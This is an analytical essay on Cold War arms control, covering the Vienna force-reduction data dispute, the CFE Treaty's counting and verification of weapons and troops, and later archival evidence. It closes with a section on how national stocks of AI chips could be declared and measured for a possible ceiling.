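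The plan still called for equal cuts. Walter Schütze, in his chapter on the talks in the report directed by Lellouche and Paolini, regards it as basically a restatement of the Eastern position of 1973. In February 1987, however, Gorbachev said he was prepared to eliminate superiorities in particular weapons on either side. In theory this meant unequal cuts, which NATO had wanted since 1973.

The larger area included Hungary and the western Soviet Union, so Soviet units could no longer escape a limit by moving just outside Central Europe. It also included France, whose absence had complicated NATO's figures.

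Moscow suggested three possible forums, one of which was the Vienna talks, expanded to include every member of both alliances. In December 1986 NATO proposed a new forum instead. Delegates from 23 states, 16 in NATO and seven in the Warsaw Pact, began drafting its mandate in February 1987. They had almost finished by October 1988, but the new talks could not begin until a wider East–West conference ended, and human rights were still in dispute there. Meanwhile, the old talks continued "with little prospect of substantive agreement", a British minister told Parliament that month, according to Hansard.

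The 23 states initialled the mandate on 10 January 1989. The Vienna talks closed on 2 February by agreement of all participants. The British government regretted that the talks had produced no treaty, but said in a written answer (Hansard, 1989) that views had converged on some principles. The governments had found a more promising negotiation but had not resolved the data dispute, although both alliances published new force figures in 1988–89.

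The negotiation on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna in March 1989. NATO proposed equal ceilings on tanks, artillery and armoured combat vehicles but not on soldiers, the reverse of its 1973 position. The allies now gave priority to eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack, which depends more on heavy weapons than on total manpower. The Warsaw Pact also wanted to limit soldiers, and in May it proposed a ceiling of 1.35 million for each side.

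Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, the month after East Germany ceased to exist. The treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

### A tank and a soldier as things to count

Satellites can detect tanks but not the men inside a barracks. Lowenthal (1992) pointed out in *The CFE Treaty*, a report for the US Congress, that a militarily useful number of tanks is also difficult to hide, because tanks need storage and regular maintenance. But the 22 states declared about 201,000 weapons between them, and Lowenthal wrote that no verification regime could keep an exact tally of so many.

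A tank is also easier to define than a soldier. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the treaty defines a tank as a tracked, heavily armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes, with a turret that turns full circle and a gun of at least 75 millimetres. An inspector can check these features on the vehicle, but can't tell by looking at a man in uniform whether he belongs in a total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* reports that negotiators who considered limiting manpower were unsure whether to count reservists, naval infantry or soldiers in transit.

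Some weapons were much harder to define than tanks. The East wanted to classify aircraft by mission and leave out interceptors and training aircraft, arguing that they did not support land forces. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could deliver munitions, and feared that exemptions by mission would create a loophole. The dispute closely resembled the argument in Vienna over soldiers who did civilian work. The two sides settled the aircraft question partly by raising the ceiling from the 5,700 that NATO had proposed to 6,800, and partly by putting land-based naval aircraft under a separate limit of 430. Armoured vehicles were also hard to define, because armies used the chassis of the American M-113 troop carrier for 21 kinds of "look-alike" vehicle that could not carry an infantry squad and so did not count.

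Tanks are also easier to locate than soldiers. A tank is usually at its unit's base, while some of the unit's men will be away. But an army can send tanks out of the treaty area by train, and this was legal before November 1990.

When a state had more weapons than its limit, it had to destroy the excess or, in a limited number of cases, convert it to civilian use. A White House fact sheet in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) describes the other parties' right to monitor this process as unlimited. Unlike a discharged soldier, a tank cut up in front of foreign inspectors cannot return to service.

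Inspectors could count the tanks they saw destroyed, but could not work out from that how many were left. The CFE Treaty therefore still needed credible starting figures, and Western governments doubted the Soviet ones within days of the first declarations.

### The missing weapons of November 1990

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates laid out books of data on long tables in Vienna's Hofburg palace and collected one another's. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, part of a history by the US inspection agency, reports that American officials later told President George H.W. Bush the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. They suspected that the data omitted 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, along with about 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft.

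Counting weapons did not prevent a large initial disagreement. The suspected gap was between 28 and 56 per cent of the 71,645 weapons the Soviet Union had declared. In 1976 the gap in ground troops had been about 20 per cent of the Eastern count.

Soviet diplomats replied that the weapons had existed but were no longer in the treaty area. Since 1989, they said, the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asian divisions or to depots beyond the Urals. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent detailed figures to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, on 13 October, five weeks before the exchange. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the Soviet numbers:

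| Soviet weapons west of the Urals | 1 July 1988 | 1 August 1990 | 18 November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 |

(The totals are sums of the columns. The published total for August 1990 is 3,000 higher, apparently through a slip in addition.)

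On these figures, holdings fell by more than 11,600 between August and November 1990, so an accurate estimate from the summer would have been too high by that amount at the time of the exchange. In January 1991 new American intelligence estimates put the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000 items, or 3 to 4 per cent of the Soviet declaration. The United States acknowledged that it had overestimated the Soviet forces remaining in the area.

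The dispute could shrink because American analysts could test the Soviet explanation. If a tank had gone from Poland to Siberia, it should have been in a depot or with a division there, and analysts could look for it in satellite photographs. The Polish soldiers disputed in 1976 had not moved, but Poland did not count them, and photographs could not show whether it should have. Shevardnadze's letter also gave Washington dates and quantities to compare with its own evidence, whereas in June 1976 the Soviet delegate had refused to answer questions about the Eastern figures.

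The weapons that Moscow had moved beyond the Urals remained outside the treaty even after the Soviet count was accepted. The Senate committee noted that American officials had once predicted the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet items, but the treaty would now require reductions of about 23,000. In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the 57,300 weapons it had moved, in a way that satellites could observe.

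A smaller disagreement, over Soviet naval units, took longer to settle. The Soviet Union had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces. Together these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Moscow argued that naval forces lay outside the treaty. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's former allies, disagreed. "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules," Baker told the new Soviet foreign minister in March 1991. Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the two governments settled the dispute.

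Like the dispute over the Poles, this one was about a counting rule, but the Soviet Union had declared exactly how many weapons it wanted to exclude. In June 1991 it agreed to keep the 3,738 weapons in their units, count them under its ceilings and remove an equal number elsewhere. The US Senate approved the treaty by 90 votes to four that November. According to Lowenthal, in a report a month later Bush still called the Soviet underreporting a violation. By the end of October 1992 every signatory had ratified the treaty.

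### The limits on personnel

The CFE Treaty contains no ceiling on soldiers. American negotiators expected that counting weapons would be hard and that counting people "could become impossible", especially while armies were reorganising or changing size quickly. Governments nevertheless agreed on two sets of troop limits outside the treaty, one of which they abandoned within months.

The first covered only American and Soviet troops stationed abroad. Bush had proposed a ceiling of about 275,000 for each country in May 1989 and a lower one in January 1990. At a meeting in Ottawa on 13 February, Shevardnadze accepted the lower figure, which limited each country to 195,000 troops in a central zone. Bush said the next day that this was also the overall ceiling for Soviet troops on foreign territory in Europe, but that the United States could keep another 30,000 outside the zone (George H.W. Bush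 Presidential Library, 1990). The Soviet official Stepanov-Mamaladze wrote in his diary that the two sides had failed to agree on numbers in Moscow shortly before, and that Baker had held to the American position.

The limit applied to ground, air and air-defence personnel. The central zone consisted of the old reduction area plus Denmark and Hungary (Hansard, 1990). In June 1990 the British government estimated that about 500,000 Soviet ground troops were there (Hansard, 1990), so at least 305,000 would have had to leave. An error in that estimate would have changed the required cut by the same amount, as it would have under the common ceiling, but the announced terms did not make the limit depend on an agreed starting figure.

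The ceiling became irrelevant before anyone could put it into a treaty. Bush had said in February that the East Europeans seemed to want the Soviet troops out, and that he doubted Gorbachev would keep troops there against their wishes. On 9 September, with Germany about to unite and Soviet units already going home, Baker announced that efforts to limit American and Soviet troop levels "have been overtaken by events".

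The 22 states that signed the CFE Treaty declared at the signing that they would not increase their authorised peacetime strength while they negotiated further on personnel. Germany also promised to limit its forces to 370,000. The follow-on talks, known as CFE-1A, began a week later. The breakup of the Soviet Union increased the number of states, and 29 signed the resulting agreement in Helsinki on 10 July 1992. The agreement is politically binding but is not a treaty in international law.

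Each state chose its own limit. There was no common ceiling and no formula for calculating cuts. A state could lower its limit by notifying the others. It could also raise it after 42 days if nobody objected, and an objection could lead to a conference. The Federation of American Scientists calls the resulting ceilings "quite high" and compares some of them with the strengths that governments declared when the limits took effect:

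| | Ceiling, July 1992 | Declared, November 1995 | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,450,000 | 818,471 | 631,529 |
| United States | 250,000 | 107,166 | 142,834 |
| Germany | 345,000 | 293,889 | 51,111 |
| Ukraine | 450,000 | 400,686 | 49,314 |
| Turkey | 530,000 | 527,670 | 2,330 |
| Poland | 234,000 | 233,870 | 130 |

Every state that reported was below its ceiling, but Armenia, Georgia and Belarus reported nothing. Most of the reductions had causes outside the agreement, such as the end of the Cold War and a shortage of money.

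The counting rule came close to the one the West had defended in Vienna. The OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (1992) limits full-time military personnel in land, air and air-defence forces, headquarters and rear services, as well as reservists called up for more than 90 days. It excludes most naval personnel, internal security forces, troops under United Nations command and soldiers passing through for up to a week. Under this rule, Poland could not have excluded its depot workers on the grounds that civilians did the same job elsewhere.

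States declare their figures every December. Until the limits took effect, they had to give only totals for most of their land and air forces. After that, they had to list the strength and location of each brigade or regiment. They declare a unit's authorised peacetime strength, which under the text should "approximate" the number serving. This avoids arguments over who is on leave, but a regiment with 1,000 peacetime posts and 930 men could declare 1,000.

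No state has to accept another's numbers, because under the text receiving information "will not imply validation or acceptance" of it. Inspectors who visit a site to check weapons can also learn how many people serve there, and if the number differs from the declaration, their hosts must explain why. The inspectors may ask whether a building is a barracks or a mess hall and may add written comments to their report, but the text provides no procedure for counting soldiers.

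The agreement also guards against transfers like those to the Soviet navy. If a state moves a unit into forces not covered by the limits, it must notify the others, and the unit's personnel continue to count toward the limit for at least a year.

### Weapons or politics

Soviet policy on inspection changed before anyone had agreed to count tanks. In September 1986, at a 35-state conference in Stockholm, Moscow accepted inspections of large military exercises with no right of refusal. In December 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and allowed inspectors to check compliance. A year later Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks.

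A ceiling on tanks would probably not have saved the Vienna talks in 1976. The Western and Eastern counts might have been closer, since American analysts could list tanks by type and location. But a treaty would still have needed declarations and inspections, and the Soviet general staff would not then explain even its national totals. In November 1990 the general staff handed over books listing its units and their weapons.

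By then the secrecy also mattered less. Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the new governments wanted Soviet troops to leave. Lowenthal reports that former members of the Pact supported the American side in the data dispute. A suspected 11,000 extra tanks would have mattered far more to NATO in 1985, when Soviet armies stood on the inner German border and no withdrawal was planned.

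Whether the limits applied to weapons or soldiers still mattered, because the same governments, with much the same access to one another's bases, treated the two differently. They accepted legally binding ceilings on weapons, equal for both alliances, and destroyed the excess in front of inspectors, but they made only political commitments on soldiers, at levels they had chosen themselves. This may be partly because large withdrawals were already under way and strict limits on troops no longer seemed necessary. But the American negotiators had put off the issue in 1990 mainly because they did not know how to verify a limit on soldiers, and the 1992 agreement did not solve that problem. It worked with approximate figures, and Russia could have undercounted its troops by 600,000 in 1995 and still been within its ceiling.

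## What later evidence shows about the true numbers and the cause of the deadlock

In the last months of the Vienna talks, both alliances published counts of their forces in Europe. These counts did not settle the dispute, because they covered far more territory than the reduction area and followed different rules. Secret Eastern government papers and the Soviet withdrawal from Germany after 1990 are more useful evidence. They support the Western view that Poland had many more men in uniform than the East counted, but they leave the number of Soviet soldiers in doubt.

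### The published figures of 1988 and 1989

In November 1988, NATO published figures that put Warsaw Pact troops between the Atlantic and the Urals at 3.09 million and its own at 2.21 million. The Warsaw Pact figure came from the pooled estimates of allied intelligence experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact replied at the end of January 1989 with a full page of figures in Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Its defence ministers concluded that the two sides were in "rough parity", and their figures put NATO slightly ahead in manpower.

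| Personnel in Europe | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Pact to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 3,090,000 | 2,213,593 | 1.40 |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 3,573,100 | 3,660,230 | 0.98 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies, 1988 | 2,143,000 | 2,340,000 | 0.92 |

The Pact's table counts 483,000 more Eastern personnel than NATO's table does, and 1.45 million more Western personnel. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* attributed the differences mainly to air force and naval personnel, whom the Pact included and NATO left out. NATO had about twice as many naval personnel in and around Europe as the Pact, so including them moved the totals towards parity. The Eastern ministers argued that "armed forces are an integral organism." They had a point, since NATO would have needed its navies to bring American reinforcements across the Atlantic. The State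 Department answered that navies would play only a peripheral part in a war in Central Europe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, it also objected that the Pact had counted American ground and air forces with missions outside Europe.

Navies alone cannot explain the difference. The Pact's table adds three people to NATO's side for every one it adds to its own, but NATO had only about twice as many naval personnel. The American forces with missions elsewhere account for some of the rest. The Pact probably also put its own ground troops well below NATO's estimate, as it had in 1976. In 1983 the Americans had counted 246,000 Pact air personnel in the reduction area alone. If NATO was right about the ground troops, subtracting them and these air personnel from the Pact's total leaves only 237,000 people, which seems too few for all its navies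 and its air forces elsewhere in Europe.

The new figures do not prove that the Eastern count for the reduction area was too low, because they also covered Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and the western Soviet Union, and a disagreement over ground troops could have been mostly about those areas. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put Pact troops almost a million below NATO's figure. NATO attributed the gap to differences in definitions and counting rules. Because Western sources differed this much, the NATO report could not show that the Western estimate in Vienna had been right.

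The weapons figures are better evidence of how candid the East was. The Pact declared 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, and 71,560 artillery pieces, rocket launchers and mortars, where NATO had estimated 43,400. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the Pact included light tanks and guns as small as 75 millimetres, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and guns of at least 100 millimetres. Even so, the Eastern governments had published a lead of almost two to one in tanks. A British Foreign Office spokesman welcomed the data and asked how the Pact defined its terms, much as the American representative in Vienna had done in December 1976.

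### What the Pact's defence ministers discussed in July 1988

The Pact's defence ministers had debated publication six months earlier, on 15 July 1988, during a meeting of Pact leaders in Warsaw. An East German record, *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, appears in *A Cardboard Castle?* (2005), a collection of Pact documents edited by the historians Vojtech Mastny and Malcolm Byrne. The Soviet minister, Dmitrii Iazov, told his colleagues, "We can no longer hide anything." He said the data must be exact because the West already knew the Pact's figures to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact published lower figures, Western intelligence would notice and accuse it of lying "before the entire world". If it published higher ones to hide its weaknesses, inspectors would find out on the spot.

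Iazov argued on practical grounds, warning that the West Germans and Americans would treat a badly prepared publication as a victory. Florian Siwicki, the Polish minister, wanted propaganda ready beforehand. General Anatolii Gribkov, chief of staff of the Pact's joint forces, reminded the meeting that it was preparing overall totals, without a breakdown by country or theatre of war. Iazov also proposed that the ministers decide what to put into storage, so the Pact could still rearrange its forces before an exact count.

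If Iazov was right that Western analysts knew the figures to within 10,000 men, their estimate could not have been 157,000 too high, and the West was right in the Vienna dispute. He may have had grounds for the claim, since a Soviet minister might have been able to compare Western estimates with the real figures. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005), Eastern spies had extensive access to secret Western plans, and the collection includes an East German assessment from December 1985 of what NATO knew about the Pact.

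But American analysts had never claimed such accuracy, and in 1973 they stated margins of 10 to 15 per cent. NATO's published tank estimate also differed from the Pact's figure by far more than 1,000, even if light tanks explain some of the gap. Iazov was trying to persuade colleagues who were used to secrecy, and exaggerating the enemy's knowledge would have helped him. He was also describing Western intelligence in 1988, which may have been better than in 1976.

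A year earlier, on 29 May 1987, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Soviet commander of the Pact's joint forces, had told Pact leaders that "two armies of three million troops each face each other" in Europe. He did not ask whether outsiders would believe the Pact's numbers. According to the *Report of Marshal V.G. Kulikov at the meeting of Warsaw Pact leaders*, he called Eastern superiority a myth that Washington used to cover its own military programmes.

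Kulikov's choice of which units to count made NATO look much larger than the Pact. He counted only combat-ready divisions and independent brigades, which left out the Pact divisions that depended on reservists. He converted these units into 96 divisions for NATO and 78 for the Pact, and gave NATO divisions 16,000 to 20,000 men and Pact divisions 10,000 to 12,000. At the middle of each range, NATO would have had 1.7 million men in these units and the Pact fewer than 900,000, although he had just said that the two armies were equal in size.

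He also said that the Pact had 1.5 times as many tanks as NATO, which had about 30,000. This implies a lead of about 15,000. Fourteen months later Iazov put the lead at 30,000, close to the 28,780 that the Pact published in January 1989. But he still told the ministers that the two sides had approximately equal manpower. Soviet commanders therefore claimed parity in soldiers not only to Western audiences but also in private, to people they had no need to deceive about NATO. This does not prove that they believed the claim, because Moscow did not always share its figures with its allies either.

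A similar debate about the 1976 figures may never have taken place. The Pact's defence ministers first met as a committee in 1969 and did not discuss the Vienna talks for at least ten years, according to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Arms Control Policymaking* (1989). Moscow decided the Eastern position and used the allies' meetings to pass it on. By 1988 the ministers were discussing arms control several times a year. In July that year, Pact leaders publicly proposed an early exchange of data, verified by on-site inspections. Giving a false figure had become riskier than in 1976, when the East declared its totals without letting anyone check them.

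### A check on the Polish count

The CIA had a figure for Polish troop strength from inside the Polish military five weeks before the East presented its data in Vienna. *Polish Peacetime and Wartime Troop Strengths*, a CIA report dated 4 May 1976, reported that Poland's plan for 1976–80 called for 414,000 soldiers in peacetime. Of these, 188,000 were operational troops, who would advance into East Germany and fight at the front while territorial defence forces protected Poland.

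No separate Eastern count of the Polish forces is available to compare with this plan, but subtracting the disputed 80,000 men from the American estimate gives a rough figure for that count.

| Polish forces | Personnel |
|---|---|
| Polish plan for 1976–80, all soldiers | 414,000 |
| American estimate, January 1983, ground and air | 326,000 |
| American estimate less the disputed 80,000 | 246,000 |
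| Polish plan for 1976–80, operational troops only | 188,000 |

Poland planned to keep 88,000 more people in uniform than the Americans later estimated, but the American figure left out the navy, border guards and internal security troops. These forces could account for the difference if the Polish plan included all of them. If it included only some, the American figure may have been too low. The Western estimate was therefore not too high for a country of Poland's military size, and the disputed 80,000 probably existed. A closer comparison isn't possible because the Polish figure is for planned strength and the American estimate is from seven years later.

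The implied Eastern count falls between the two Polish totals, about 58,000 above the figure for operational troops. One would expect this if the East had included the combat forces and some of their support but left out much of the rest, as its negotiators had proposed in the spring of 1976.

A later Polish document suggests one group that such a rule would have removed. In March 1980 a delegation from the Polish General Staff visited its Soviet counterpart, and the CIA obtained the delegation's report and translated it as *Miscellaneous* (1980). The Poles noted that the Soviet army trained most of its junior specialists inside their units. Poland sent almost all its non-commissioned officers and junior specialists to schools, so about a third were away at any time. The East wanted to exclude military personnel in schools, which would have reduced the Polish total by a larger share than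 the Soviet one. The report does not give the number of men involved or describe Czechoslovak training, so it cannot fully explain why the gap was large for Poland and small for Czechoslovakia.

The same visit covered "procedural tactics" for the Vienna talks, three months before the East presented its updated figures. The two general staffs were evidently coordinating their actions in Vienna, though this does not show that they falsified anything. American negotiators could not have used the Polish plan to challenge the East, because the CIA circulated it under a codeword for its most sensitive agents. If they had quoted its figure of 414,000 in Vienna, Warsaw would have realized that someone had passed on the plan.

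### The Soviet soldiers who left Germany

The best physical check on the size of the Soviet forces is the number that went home. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The European Context*, gives 363,700 Soviet military personnel in Germany in 1990 and none in 1994. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, in *Remembering Russia's Retreat* (2004), puts the force at about 340,000 troops, with another 207,000 civilian staff and family members.

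The figures exchanged in Vienna covered Soviet forces in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. In 1972, 20 of the 27 Soviet divisions in this area were in East Germany. If all other Soviet personnel were distributed in the same proportion, the American estimate of 545,000 for January 1983 implies about 404,000 in East Germany. Subtracting the disputed 50,000 first gives about 367,000.

| Soviet forces in East Germany | Personnel |
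|---|---|
| Share of the American estimate for 1983 | 404,000 |
| The same, less the disputed 50,000 | 367,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1990 | 363,700 |
| Deutsche Welle, force withdrawn by 1994 | 340,000 |

The 1990 figure is close to the Eastern count, but it may omit troops who had already left, since the withdrawal began in 1989. Gorbachev had announced in December 1988 that six Soviet tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe. By American figures for 1983, the average Soviet division had about 10,400 men. If four divisions had left East Germany before the 1990 figure was compiled, about 405,000 men would have been there originally, which matches the Western estimate. If none had left, the Eastern count fits better. The two later sources also differ by almost 24,000 men, nearly half of the disputed 50,000.

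According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union withdrew another 337,000 personnel from elsewhere, but this total combines several Central European countries with the Baltic states, so it cannot be used to complete the comparison. The withdrawals show that neither side's count was wholly invented, but they are too imprecise to show which side was right about the disputed tenth of the Soviet force.

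Archives could in principle provide better evidence. After unification, the West German government took over the records of the East German army, and its defence ministry published a study of them, *Warsaw Pact Military Planning in Central Europe*. As its title suggests, the study dealt with war plans. Kramer (2025), in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, reports that the first historians to use the East German archives also learned mainly about plans and exercises, including those for the early use of nuclear weapons. Numbers in secret papers need as much care as published ones. A 1987 document cited by Bluth lists 16 independent brigades for the Pact, while Kulikov gave a figure of 14 in the same year. To settle the Soviet part of the dispute, historians would need the unit strengths behind the declared total of 805,000 ground troops and the rule for deciding which units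 to include.

### Whether the numbers caused the deadlock

The argument that the data dispute blocked a treaty rests on the size of the cuts. To reach the common ceiling, the Pact would have had to remove 157,000 more men on the West's count than on its own, and treaty wording could not hide that difference. Soviet foreign minister Shevardnadze seemed to share this view of why the talks failed. In January 1989 he conceded that initial data mattered but said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", and warned that long arguments over counting methods could obstruct the new negotiation. A senior European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that NATO had also become more interested in limits it could verify than in a statistical baseline.

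The order of events weakens this case. When the East presented its first figures in June 1976, the talks had already been stuck for two and a half years because the East wanted equal percentage cuts and NATO wanted an equal ceiling. They stayed stuck after December 1985, when NATO stopped asking for agreed figures before a first withdrawal. The data dispute could therefore have been the main obstacle only between those dates, most clearly after the East accepted the common ceiling in 1978. However, the failure in 1986 is only weak evidence against the dispute as a cause, because NATO's demand for inspections, which the East rejected, arose partly from it.

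Sceptics about the dispute point to what each side gained from talking. The Heritage Foundation argued that the West was initially interested in the talks mainly as a way to stop the gradual unravelling of NATO's conventional defences. The talks served that purpose without a treaty, and the West did not offer one that Moscow was likely to sign.

This explains why Western governments could tolerate a deadlock, but it does not show that they wanted one. A government using the data as a pretext would have had little reason to drop its demand for data in 1985. It might have done so if it was confident that the East would reject the inspections, but Britain and West Germany had pressed for the change because they wanted a visible result.

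The evidence about Soviet motives is stronger, because some of it comes from East German military archives. Bluth drew on them in concluding that Moscow wanted to keep its advantages while constraining West Germany, a view summarised in the Wilson Center's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe During the Cold War*. An East German paper from April 1973, which Bluth cites, already discussed how to use the question of Hungary tactically. He examined both sides' aims further in his book *Shadows of War* (2020). If he is right about Soviet aims, the Western plan was unacceptable to Moscow whatever the troop count, because it would have removed the Pact's advantage and let NATO decide how many West German troops to keep.

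Bluth also found that Soviet military leaders in the 1980s thought the conventional balance was shifting towards the West. The documents that Mastny and Byrne collected also show Pact commanders feeling increasingly at a disadvantage from the late 1970s, especially in technology, while Western governments saw an overwhelming Eastern lead. Generals who believed this could accept the Western figure for their own troops and still refuse to send a quarter of them home. Their belief also helps explain the claim of parity, since they could regard a larger army as compensation for what they saw as NATO's better weapons.

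Kramer suggests a further reason for Moscow to keep its troops where they were. He argues that the Pact's main purpose was to keep Communist governments in power within the bloc. In August 1980, two months after the East updated its figures in Vienna, the Soviet leadership authorised the mobilisation of 100,000 combat troops for possible use in Poland. Soviet divisions in Central Europe had to keep these governments in power as well as defend against NATO, and they would still have had to do so after any agreement with the West on troop numbers.

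The main change in the late 1980s was greater Soviet interest in a treaty, which the CIA traced to Gorbachev's wish to reduce the burden of defence spending and improve relations with the West. Meiers (2019) notes in *Between the Blocs* that Gorbachev came to treat unequal reductions as a binding principle for arms control. A government that has decided to make larger cuts than its opponent loses less by admitting that its forces are larger. The Pact published its figures only after this decision, which suggests that Soviet policy shaped the secrecy about numbers at least as much as the secrecy shaped policy. Iazov's nervousness in July 1988 shows that disclosure still meant a loss of prestige, even for a leadership that wanted an agreement.

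The data dispute was hard to separate from the other motives. Moscow did not want large unequal cuts, and its declared figures spared it from making them. Even the Western governments that most wanted a treaty could not accept those figures without rejecting their own intelligence estimates. If inspectors had been able to count every soldier in 1976 and had found 805,000, NATO would have lost its main reason for refusing nearly equal cuts, and a treaty would have been possible. With a count of 962,000, the Soviet Union would have faced a withdrawal that it showed no willingness to make until Gorbachev.

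## How well national stocks of AI chips can be counted

A ceiling on AI chips would need a unit, a counting rule and a baseline, as the common ceiling on soldiers did. AI chips are processors designed for the huge number of simple calculations that AI models require. Only a few companies design the advanced ones, and most of them publish their revenue, so analysts start with better evidence than Western intelligence had for the Warsaw Pact's armies. Analysts know much less about where the chips go after the sale, especially those that end up in China.

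### What a government would declare

Unlike soldiers, most AI chips belong to companies rather than to a state. A government would therefore have to collect returns from cloud providers, AI developers and data-centre operators to declare its compute stock, meaning the total AI hardware it holds or controls on a given date. The United States could get most of its total from a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a digest from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes datasets on AI hardware. A useful return would give the number of chips of each model at each site, name their owner and operator, and state which were running or in storage.

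The declaration would also need an exact date. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 10 per cent a month. If one country declared its chips as of 1 January and another as of 1 February, the gap could matter as much as the 10 per cent margin of error in the CIA's count of Soviet troops. In 1980 the negotiators in Vienna were still arguing over figures for 1976. If a country's computing capacity grew at the world rate, figures only a year old would cover less than a third of it.

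### Chips, H100 equivalents, operations and power

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a plain count to mean much, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* measures capacity in H100 equivalents. The H100 is a 2022 chip from Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI compute. Its rated peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. Dividing another chip's rated peak by that figure gives its value in H100s.

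The A100, Nvidia's previous model, is worth about 0.32 of H100. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* equates 215,200 A100s from one quarter of 2022 with 67,855 H100s, and lists a power draw of 400 watts for an A100 and 700 for an H100. With these values, two imaginary countries change places depending on the unit:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | 900,000 | 200,000 |
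| H100 chips | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| H100 equivalents | 384,000 | 463,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 760 quintillion | 916 quintillion |
| Power draw of the chips alone | 430 megawatts | 360 megawatts |

Country A has more chips and more power, and Country B has more computing capacity. A common ceiling of 700,000 chips would require A to give up 300,000 and B to give up none. A would presumably give up A100s and lose only a quarter of its computing capacity. A common ceiling of 400,000 H100 equivalents would require cuts only from B. The ceiling on chips would do little to stop growth in computing capacity, since A could replace its remaining A100s with newer models and stay within the limit.

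The real figures for China show the same effect. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, China has acquired about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but only about 10 per cent of the computing capacity, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are more powerful than the H100. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as equivalent to 2 million H100s.

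Ranking countries by total operations per second gives the same order as ranking them by H100 equivalents, as long as everyone counts operations on numbers of the same length. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry uses such a total for its national target of 9,800 quintillion operations per second by 2030. The target equals about 5 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations and 9.9 million if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

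Rated peaks also leave out much of what makes a chip useful. A chip cannot reach its peak while it waits for data from its memory or neighbouring chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If that trend continued under a fixed ceiling on 8-bit operations, countries that replaced old chips with new ones could still raise their capacity to run agents by more than three-quarters a year.

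OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later. Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. But the same amount of power can support very different amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei has filled with its own Ascend chips. The site has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts for each. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the same supply could run up to 243,000 of them if the servers and networks around them needed no electricity. The real number would be lower, but still well above 81,000.

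### Which chips count, and for which country

A treaty would need a threshold for what counts as an AI chip. Epoch AI's hardware database lists more than 180 models, and companies release new ones every year, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smaller designers. This is reasonable for estimating a world total, because these five companies account for most of it, but a treaty that covered only their chips would exempt every other company's.

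The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips in storage, which estimates from sales include but estimates from power use leave out. Exempting stored chips would let a country keep a reserve outside the ceiling, much as NATO wanted American tanks to stay in Western Europe after their crews had gone home. Old chips matter less. The stock grows 3.3-fold a year, so hardware from the past two years makes up about 91 per cent of it.

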